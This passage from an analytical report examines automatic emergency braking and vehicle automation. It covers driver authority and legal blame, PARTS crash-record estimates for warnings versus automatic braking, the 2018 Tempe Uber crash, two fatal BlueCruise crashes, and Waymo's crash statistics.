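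Blocking the driver is also harder to justify in an emergency than in ordinary traffic, where a driver who cannot overtake loses only a little time. If the car blocks a swerve, the obstacle is still ahead, so the car also has to brake. At high speed it may be too late to stop, and the car then has to determine whether hitting the obstacle at a reduced speed is better than hitting the vehicle in the next lane.

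### Whether a human must keep final authority

A common principle in automation design is that humans are responsible for safety and must therefore have the final say. Similarly, Article 13.1 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control "in all circumstances" and always to be able to perform every manoeuvre required.

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, argued that warnings fully comply with this wording because the driver decides whether to act on them. Automatic braking does not fully comply because the car decides when to take over. Being able to override the braking restores some of the driver's authority, but Inagaki said this gives the driver only a slight chance to act as the final authority.

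A strict reading of the driver's legal authority would rule out interventions that help drivers who have lost control of the situation, such as an unconscious driver who cannot brake. The UN's vehicle rules are less strict. They allow AEB as long as the driver can override it, and they also cover Level 3 systems.

Japan long took a more cautious approach. Itoh reported in 2008 that the country prohibited automatic braking meant to avoid a crash, because some people feared that drivers would rely on it too much. In 2011, Inagaki described systems that could only make a crash less severe, and attributed this limit to the same concern among regulators.

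Any rule that delays braking until a crash is certain will cause some crashes that earlier braking could have prevented. At 50 km/h, a car can avoid a stationary obstacle if it brakes fully 0.87 seconds before it would hit. If we assume that the rule delays braking until 0.6 seconds before, the car hits the obstacle at 28 km/h.

Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. Adaptive cruise control works for hours, so a driver who relies on it can relax or concentrate on finding the route. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to do anything else. Drivers also rarely see it work, so they have little experience to base trust on. If it failed, they would have no time to step in, and Inagaki thought few would risk their lives on it.

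The argument is convincing for the emergency itself but less so for the ordinary driving before it. A driver who trusts the automatic braking may follow other vehicles more closely or look at a phone slightly longer. Those habits bring a small benefit on every trip, while the emergency may never happen. The drivers described earlier who watched their car hit an obstacle also show that people can rely on automation at great risk to themselves, although those drivers were supervising a car that had driven well for half an hour.

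Over-reliance would therefore be a reason to measure how AEB changes ordinary driving. It would justify banning automatic braking only if those changes caused more harm than the braking prevented. In the illustration above, automatic braking prevented 90 of 100 crashes and warnings prevented 54. If over-reliance led to 40 additional emergencies, automatic braking would prevent 126 of 140 crashes and leave 14, compared with the 46 left with warnings. Automatic braking would lose its advantage at 360 additional emergencies, assuming the brakes worked equally well in all of them.

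People may notice mistakes that the car cannot, which is another reason to give them the final say when they have time to look and know what to do. But most drivers in the phantom braking experiment could not use their authority, and drivers whose cars were about to swerve correctly sometimes prevented it by gripping the wheel. Leaving the decision to the driver in the last second therefore does not ensure that the outcome reflects the driver's judgement.

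People can also have authority before an emergency begins. Engineers and regulators decide what evidence a car needs before it may brake, and an owner may be able to choose when warnings come. They can make these decisions calmly and revise them after investigating crashes. This authority differs from the driver's, since someone who disagrees with a regulator's choice may still have to accept it.

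### Blame when there was no time to act

A legal right to intervene can make a driver responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming people for failing to act within an extremely short time just because they had full authority. If the car proposes braking only half a second before it is too late, the driver has the final say but not enough time to use it.

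The methods used in court can make this problem worse. According to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the driver is legally responsible for the car even when an assistance system influences it, possibly wrongly. Experts who reconstruct a crash compare the driver with an attentive person and use standard response times from manual driving. For an urgent, surprising event, these are about 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for braking and 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for steering.

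The same simulator study tested whether these times are realistic when the car is steering itself. In tight bends on a country road, the simulated car drifted into the oncoming lane, as two real cars had in earlier tests. In those tests, the message telling the driver to take over the steering appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line.

None of the 32 participants controlled the situation safely. Their steering response times were between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. If an expert allows 1.2 seconds for a driver who needs 1.74, they leave out 0.54 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 12 metres. That error could make an unavoidable crash look like the driver's fault.

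A standard that no participant could meet is a poor test of whether a driver was careless. A fairer standard would be what an attentive driver could have done once the danger or the car's signal became noticeable, judged by response times for the kind of automation in use. Drivers would still be responsible for looking at a phone when they should have been supervising, or for ignoring a proposal that came early enough.

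The design also affects who is likely to be blamed. Under intermediate automation, the driver carries out every manoeuvre and can easily seem responsible for the result, even when the car proposed the wrong one. If a car swerves correctly but the driver holds the wheel straight in fright, an investigator could call the crash a deliberate override. With hard protection, the driver cannot interfere, so investigators are more likely to look to the manufacturer. A carmaker might therefore have a legal reason to give drivers the final say, even though few of them can use it.

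Better records would make it easier to assign blame fairly. Under a UN rule that came into force in October 2022, new vehicles will store what their assistance systems did during the last five seconds before a collision. That is long enough to include a proposal made 2.7 seconds before impact, so an investigator could compare its timing with the last moment to brake. The record may still not show whether the driver had seen the danger, or whether they turned the wheel suddenly by choice or by reflex.

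## Crash records of cars that warn and cars that brake

Crash records include the tired, distracted and surprised drivers whom track tests leave out. They allow one rough comparison of the two designs, between cars with only forward collision warning (FCW) and cars that also have automatic emergency braking (AEB). The comparison is rough because an alarm gives the driver less help than a proposal to brake or swerve would.

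### A sixth fewer crashes, or half

The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) linked the equipment records of 47 million vehicles to police crash reports from 13 states. The study estimated how much less often vehicles with collision warning or automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead than vehicles with neither.

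| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with FCW only | Reduction with FCW and AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% (13 to 20%) | 49% (48 to 50%) |
| With any injury | 19% (13 to 25%) | 53% (51 to 54%) |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 21% (−7 to 41%) | 42% (33 to 50%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from the limited number of crashes. The FCW range for serious crashes includes zero, so the warning may have had no effect on them.

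CarExpert, an Australian motoring site, reports a 13% reduction with forward collision warning (FCW) alone. The study's estimate is 16%, and 13% is the bottom of its confidence interval.

By these estimates, cars that would have 100 such crashes with neither system would have 84 with FCW and 51 with both. Adding automatic braking therefore prevents 39% of the crashes that still happen with a warning alone.

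Earlier American studies listed by PARTS found a similar gap. University of Michigan researchers studied General Motors vehicles and found 25% fewer injury crashes with FCW alone and 55% fewer with both FCW and automatic emergency braking. IIHS studied several makes and found reductions of 20% and 56%. IIHS counted crashes per day of insurance cover, a different method from the one PARTS used, so a flaw in either method is unlikely to explain the gap.

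### How to estimate crashes that did not happen

A car that spends more time in traffic will have more crashes, whatever its equipment, and police reports do not record how far each car has driven. PARTS gets around this by using another kind of crash as a measure of time in traffic. The method is called quasi-induced exposure and has three steps:

1. Count the crashes that AEB should prevent, in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead.
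2. Count crashes that AEB should not affect. PARTS uses those in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car, because a car's own AEB cannot brake the vehicle behind it.
3. Divide the first number by the second, and compare the result for cars with and without AEB.

The counts in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), published in January of that year, show how this works:

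| | Cars with AEB | Cars without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 115,248 | 467,649 |
| Another vehicle ran into them | 364,432 | 618,350 |
| First number ÷ second number | 0.32 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, which would mean that AEB prevents 58% of these crashes. But the cars with AEB are newer on average, and they may have different drivers and be driven on different roads. The analysts therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of AEB while holding other recorded factors constant. These included the driver's age and sex, the weather, the light, the speed limit, and the type and model year of the vehicle. The estimate fell to 49%, so part of the 58% was due to differences in these other factors.

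Nearly all of the newest cars have AEB, so there are few similar cars without it to compare them with, and new cars tend to crash less anyway. For cars from model year 2020 onwards, PARTS therefore also subtracted an estimate of the general advantage of newer cars from the effect of AEB.

### What could still distort the estimates

The method assumes that AEB does not change how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. This is doubtful, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may get hit. Each such crash would add to the count of cars with AEB that were hit from behind, and so make AEB look better even though it caused the crash.

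The 2022 study offers a partial check, because PARTS repeated the calculation with a different comparison group, cars in angled collisions at intersections. The estimate for FCW alone stayed at 16%, but the one for FCW with AEB fell from 49% to 46%. The drop could be explained by cars with AEB being hit from behind about 6% more often because of their braking. AEB may instead prevent a few of the intersection crashes, which would make the 46% too low. PARTS has listed whether cars with AEB are in more front-to-rear crashes as a subject for later research. Whatever the reason, the drop is small compared with the gap between the estimates for warning alone and warning with braking.

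Other gaps in the data are harder to check:

- The records show what equipment a car left the factory with, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If drivers switch off irritating warnings, FCW will look less effective than it is when in use. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), a press release from the non-profit that runs PARTS, says future studies will try to find out whether the systems were on.
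- Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with safety equipment. Age and sex are only rough guides to how someone drives.
- Cars with only FCW may also have had worse sensors than cars with AEB. PARTS allowed for the vehicle model in 2022, but not for differences in sensors and software. Some of the gap between 16% and 49% may therefore come from better detection.
- Police reports are often incomplete. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a conference paper on the 2022 study, say that the analysts dropped about 10% of the records because information was missing.

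The carmakers in PARTS also have an interest in good results, although MITRE carries out the analysis and NHTSA takes part. PARTS does not publish results for individual makes, so outsiders cannot use its studies to identify poor systems.

### Where braking helps more and less

For the January 2025 study, PARTS nearly tripled its data, to 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. The increase is statistically significant and consistent with the improvement in track tests over the same period.

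AEB was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. PARTS also measured about a 4% greater reduction in crashes for every 1,000 pounds (450 kg) less that the car with AEB weighed. Models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests did worse on the road too, which suggests that such tests are useful.

In the 2022 study, the reduction with FCW and AEB was 50% in daylight and 42% in the dark. It was 50% on straight roads but 34% on curves, where it is harder for the car to identify which vehicle is in its path. For drivers aged 75 and over, it was 34%.

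The reduction was only 24% where the speed limit was below 25 mph (40 km/h), which is surprising because it is much easier to stop from low speed. PARTS points out that some systems do not work below a minimum speed, and that police reports miss many slow crashes.

### Fewer injuries, but less effect on the worst crashes

In November 2025, PARTS used the same data to study injuries. Its announcement, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, speaks of "up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes". The study itself, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), gives these reductions for AEB:

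| Front-to-rear crashes | Model years 2015–2023 | Model years 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 44.3% |

The "60%" is therefore 58.5% rounded up, and it applies only to the newest cars. The improvement from older to newer cars was also less certain for injuries than for crashes in general. The improvement for injuries was not statistically significant after the analysts corrected for multiple comparisons.

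AEB can reduce injuries even when it fails to prevent a crash. If it slows a car from 50 to 20 km/h before impact, a crash that would have injured someone may only dent a bumper, and so not count as an injury crash. PARTS could not separate these crashes from the ones AEB prevented, so the 55.3% combines both effects.

PARTS says high speeds and drunk drivers may explain the smaller reduction in serious and fatal crashes. At very high speed, a car may not detect an obstacle far enough ahead to stop. The data contained too few deaths to reliably estimate the reduction in fatal crashes alone, and PARTS plans to study fatal crashes using a national database.

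### Why the benefit for pedestrians is so small

AEB that also responds to pedestrians reduced crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, by only 9% (confidence interval 3 to 14%). In 2022, PARTS had estimated a 4% reduction but could not rule out zero effect. In the injury study, the reduction was 10% for serious and fatal crashes, which is too close to the overall figure to show a difference.

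These estimates depend much more on the statistical corrections than those for front-to-rear crashes do. Without corrections, the counts in the January 2025 study give a reduction of 26%, so the corrections removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit. PARTS warned in 2022 that its pedestrian results changed a lot depending on which factors it included. The true benefit could therefore lie outside the confidence interval, which assumes that the analysts chose the right factors.

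Even so, the benefit could plausibly be much smaller for pedestrian crashes than for front-to-rear crashes. A vehicle ahead is large and usually in view for some time, while a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked car or be hard to detect in the dark. The 9% is also an average across good and bad systems from nine model years.

The records contain no figure for how well a warning alone protects pedestrians. The average for automatic braking is weak evidence about cases like the child behind the parked cars, where the driver has almost no time to respond to an alarm.

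### Insurance claims

Insurance data include many minor crashes that never reach the police. Warnings look more useful in one early insurance study than they do from the 16% figure. According to Claims Journal (2014), the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, studied Honda Accords with forward-collision and lane-departure warnings but no automatic braking. Compared with Accords without the warnings, claims were 14% lower for damage to other people's vehicles and property, 27% lower for injuries to people in the Accords, and 40% lower for injuries to others.

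The 14% is more impressive than it sounds, because it applies to all damage claims, not just those from front-to-rear crashes. But the cars had both warnings, so the study could not isolate the effect of FCW. The drivers who chose the better-equipped cars may also have been more careful.

Recent claims studies rarely cover cars that only warn. In HLDI's (2025) study of Mazda's systems, even the most basic package combined forward collision warning with automatic emergency braking. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the packages reduced claims on models from 2015 to 2023, and that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the systems. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* adds that the larger packages contained more advanced versions of the same technologies. A car with more features may therefore have done better simply because its emergency braking was better.

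Sensors make a damaged car more expensive to repair. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI's Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026) reports that insurers still pay out less overall, because cars with crash avoidance systems have far fewer claims.

### A result from Australia and New Zealand that disagrees

Only one of these studies found a larger reduction with warnings than with braking. Budd, Newstead and Stephens (2020), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Autonomous Emergency Braking and Forward Collision Warning*, analysed police-reported crashes in Australia and New Zealand from 2013 to 2017, concentrating on those that AEB would almost certainly have prevented or made less severe.

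| | Reduction with FCW only | Reduction with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal and serious injuries | 40% (14 to 59%) | 27% (8 to 42%) |
| Minor injuries | No evidence of a reduction | 19% (12 to 25%) |

The two ranges for serious injuries overlap so much that the study does not show warnings to be better. Very few cars had FCW without AEB, and Budd and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from the FCW result. It would also be odd for a warning to prevent two fifths of serious injuries without measurably reducing minor ones or crashes that only damaged vehicles.

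The 27% for AEB is probably too low. It comes from car models in which only some versions had AEB. The researchers could not always tell which version had crashed, so cars without AEB diluted the result. Most of the systems also worked only at low speed.

Older studies of low-speed AEB, summarised by Budd and colleagues, found reductions in rear-end crashes of 27% in Sweden, 31% in the United States and 38% across six countries. The Swedish and US studies covered only Volvos. These reductions are smaller than the 49% from PARTS, as one would expect from systems that mostly worked only up to 30 km/h.

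### The driver's response or the car's brakes

None of these studies separates the crashes that drivers avoided by responding to the alert from those that the car avoided by braking. Every car with AEB in the 2025 PARTS studies also had FCW, and avoided crashes have no police reports to show whether the driver or the car braked first.

The 2022 figures allow a rough guess at the share of warned drivers who respond in time. FCW and AEB together prevent 49 crashes in 100. If the warning works equally well in both kinds of car, the driver's response to it would have been enough to prevent 16 of those, and the other 33 would have needed the car's brakes. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the share of warned drivers who respond in time is the number of crashes that a warning prevents divided by the number that automatic braking prevents, which here is 16 ÷ 49, or about a third.

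The earlier illustration of false brakings assumed a share of 60%. If the share is a third, it would take about 60 false brakings per emergency, rather than 36, to cancel the advantage of automatic braking. The true share could well be higher than a third if many drivers had switched their warnings off, or if the cars with only FCW had poorer sensors. It could be lower if AEB often brakes but fails to prevent the crash, because the model assumes that its braking always works.

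A better answer would need recordings of when each car warned, when the driver braked and when the car braked by itself, including in near-crashes. The truck recordings that Schindler and colleagues studied contain some of this. Drivers were usually already braking when full emergency braking began, but the recordings do not show whether they would have stopped in time without help.

It is also uncertain how much better a proposed manoeuvre would work than an alarm. When the alarm warns of a vehicle ahead, many drivers will take it as a sign to brake, so an explicit instruction to brake might add little. A proposal could help more when swerving is the only way to avoid a crash, but these crash records include no cars that propose manoeuvres.

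### Warning and steering at the edge of the lane

Systems that keep a car in its lane allow a second comparison between warning and acting. A lane departure warning only alerts a driver who is drifting out of the lane, while lane keeping assistance briefly steers the car back. Some cars also have lane centring, which steers continuously. PARTS estimated how much each combination reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road:

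| Equipment | All road-departure crashes | With a moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7%) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4%) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5% (3.1 to 7.4%) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2%) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4% (1.3 to 7.4%) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9%) |

Only the cars that steer as well as warn had a clear benefit, and it is much smaller and less certain than the benefit of automatic braking. The ranges for warning and steering overlap. In the 2022 study, the reduction in crashes with lane keeping fell from 8% to 2% when PARTS switched to intersection crashes as the comparison group, and the 2% was indistinguishable from zero. Single cars often leave the road in rural areas, where cars are seldom hit from behind, so neither comparison group measures exposure to this danger well.

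According to PARTS, drivers also switch off lane systems much more often than AEB, possibly about half the time. Lane systems may therefore work better when they are on than these figures indicate.

Steering a drifting car back into its lane is much easier than swerving around an obstacle, so the results are weak evidence about automatic emergency steering. None of these studies estimates how automatic emergency steering affects crashes. Even if more cars on the road had it, researchers would need to know whether the driver or the car started each swerve, and a police report is unlikely to record that.

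## Self-driving cars with and without a human backup

The crash records for automatic braking come from cars that people drive. In a self-driving car, software also does the ordinary driving, and the human, if there is one, is only a backup. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian because its software misjudged her path and the human backup was not watching the road.

### The Tempe crash

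On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at 72 km/h under the control of driving software developed by Uber, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives this timeline from the car's own data:

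| Time before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
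| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

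The sensors had detected the woman when she was almost 110 metres away, and braking at less than 2 m/s² would then have stopped the car. But the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

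### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the car delayed braking for one second while the software checked the danger and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

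After the pause, the car braked only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Concern about false activations is reasonable, because enough of them can cancel the benefit of automatic braking. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not link those crashes to false braking. But the pause made sense only if the operator could use it, and she got no signal when it began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Even intermediate automation would have helped her more, since the car would have proposed braking as soon as it recognised the emergency.

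Removing the pause would not have been enough to prevent the crash, because the car, going by its recorded speeds, was only about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking then but kept to Uber's limit on how quickly deceleration could build up, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. If it had used nearly all the available grip, after the usual quarter-second for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at about 27 km/h. These estimates leave out the extra time a slower car would have given her to get clear.

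### The operator and the factory brakes

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She started steering about a second after looking up and braked about 0.7 seconds after that, which is quick for a surprised driver. She responded too late because she had been looking away for the previous five seconds.

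The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or to slow down before hitting her. In the dashboard video, the woman appears only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the video shows.

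The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor safety management and supervision. The company had removed the second person from its test cars a few months earlier and rarely checked the videos of its operators. The operator in this crash had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The studies of supervising drivers described earlier suggest that such experience makes people less prepared for a failure.

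Volvo had fitted the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was to avoid conflicts between the two companies' systems, not because of false alarms. The companies feared that the Volvo and Uber radars would interfere with each other, and the brake system had no way to prioritise one command if it received two at once.

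In Volvo's simulations, its systems would have issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, often because the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and has an interest in a good result, so this is probably the best its systems could have done.

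The simulation suggests, as a rough estimate, that the impact speed would have fallen to about 40 km/h if the operator had braked hard 1.7 seconds after the warning, which is how long she actually took to brake after looking up. The warning would have helped, but much less than automatic braking by the car.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later with different software and rules:

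- The software no longer delays braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if it can only make the crash less severe.
- Deceleration can build up four times as fast.
- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
- Volvo's warning and automatic braking stay on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies set rules for which braking command takes priority.
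- Two people ride in each car, and a camera checks whether the one in the driver's seat is watching the road.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software. The simulated car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Gentle braking is enough at that distance. Better prediction would therefore have prevented the emergency, whereas removing the pause would only have helped once it had begun.

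Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a loop of about 1.6 km. Its report is therefore weak evidence about false braking at 72 km/h, the speed in the Tempe crash.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free Fords

Ordinary drivers now supervise automation on motorways without the training or camera checks that Uber's later operators had. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, but they must still watch the road.

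NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) covers two nighttime crashes in early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |
| Did the driver brake or steer? | No | No |
| Did the car brake or steer to avoid the crash? | No | No |
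| Collision warning | None | Requested at most 0.2 s before impact |
| Driver's attention | Mostly on the navigation screen | Probably on a phone |

The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was around twice the legal limit.

Both drivers had time to respond. In San Antonio, the stationary car was in clear view for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. In Philadelphia, a bend limited the view to about 5 seconds, and another car blocked it for part of that time. At the speed limit, the view would have lasted almost 8 seconds.

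In each case, the driver of another car had just swerved around the same obstacle. The one in San Antonio changed lanes safely, but the one in Philadelphia lost control and hit the barriers.

Ford's cars have a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. In San Antonio, the system sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. But a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so a driver could look mostly at the screen without triggering another alert. In Philadelphia, the camera registered the driver as looking ahead, probably because she was holding her phone in her line of sight. Neither car therefore had a human backup, even though the monitoring system classified both drivers as attentive.

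### Why the Fords did not brake

The cars were allowed to brake by themselves, but their software did not identify the danger. The NTSB found that false alarms had again influenced the design. Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a bridge or road sign for a stationary car, and Ford was concerned about sudden braking in fast traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

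AEB has no such cut-off, but it acts only when the combined camera and radar data give it high confidence. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stationary car just 0.4 seconds before impact, and its confidence was too low to trigger the brakes. Full braking then would have cut the impact speed by only about 12 km/h, so a lower confidence threshold would have made little difference unless the system had also detected the car earlier.

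Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car under such conditions. The US standard for AEB, which does not apply to these older cars, would require them to brake for a vehicle ahead at these speeds, but not to stop fully. According to the NTSB, a car travelling at 119 km/h that starts braking at the distance needed to stop from 100 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 63 km/h. The NTSB cites a study in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash falls from about 76% at 119 km/h to less than 1% at 63 km/h.

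The NTSB recommended that Ford keep AEB switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use. At the time of the report, drivers could turn AEB off and still drive hands-free.

### Counting crashes with supervised automation

These two cases do not show how often supervised automation fails. US carmakers must report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use shortly beforehand, but they can report only the ones they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it.

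Tesla reported 2,439 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35, three of them fatal. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, but Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect such crashes. The totals also don't account for how far the cars drove, so they cannot be used to rank the two systems.

The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that compared similar Nissans and BMWs and found no lower crash rate in cars with Level 2 automation than in those with only crash avoidance systems. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems. But it suggests that having software do the routine steering and braking adds little safety if a human must still catch its mistakes.

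### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
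|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| With any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the regulator. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding motorways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

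Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries in this way.

The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, even though fast braking might be expected to help most there. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo's own brakes cannot prevent. The much larger reduction at intersections is probably due in large part to ordinary driving, such as stopping at red lights and giving way.

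### Independent checks and criticism

An outside study supports the direction of these results. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four of the cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the study found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

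Critics are less convinced that the comparison is fair. In January, before the IIHS study came out, Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knows. Axios points out that companies report their data differently, so there is no common standard for judging their safety claims. Even IIHS wants better federal monitoring of automated vehicles. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

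The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Professional drivers would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says there are no public data on the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

A report that circulated in New York in July nevertheless concluded that Waymos were more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hailing drivers. Miller (2026) disputes this in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*. A third of the report's statistical case rested on one crash in San Francisco, in which a human-driven Tesla going 158 km/h hit a line of cars waiting at a red light. One of those cars then bumped an empty Waymo that had also stopped there. With so few deaths, counting crashes regardless of fault can reverse the conclusion.

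### The always-attentive driver

To compare its cars with a good driver instead of an average one, Waymo built a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. The company calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Nobody knows how many miles real drivers drive in that state, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver and has to use simulations.

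In 2022, Waymo re-simulated crashes it had reconstructed for an earlier study, this time with the model driver in place of its own software. TechYes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance* reports that the model driver performed very well but Waymo's software did better, sometimes avoiding a collision.

This comparison is better evidence about emergencies than the crash rates are, because it removes drink and distraction from the human side. But Waymo made both the model and the software it was testing. If the model driver responds a little too slowly, the software will look better than it is. The software may also have avoided some crashes by driving more slowly or keeping a larger gap beforehand, rather than by braking quickly. A fairer test would start the software and the model driver at the same speed and position, and report braking and swerving separately.

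### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The scene resembled the US test with a child behind parked cars, but the speed was lower. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 27 km/h in a 40 km/h school zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

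Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the impact speed as just under 10 km/h. NTD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* quotes the company as saying that, by its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 23 km/h. The NTSB has not published an impact speed of its own.

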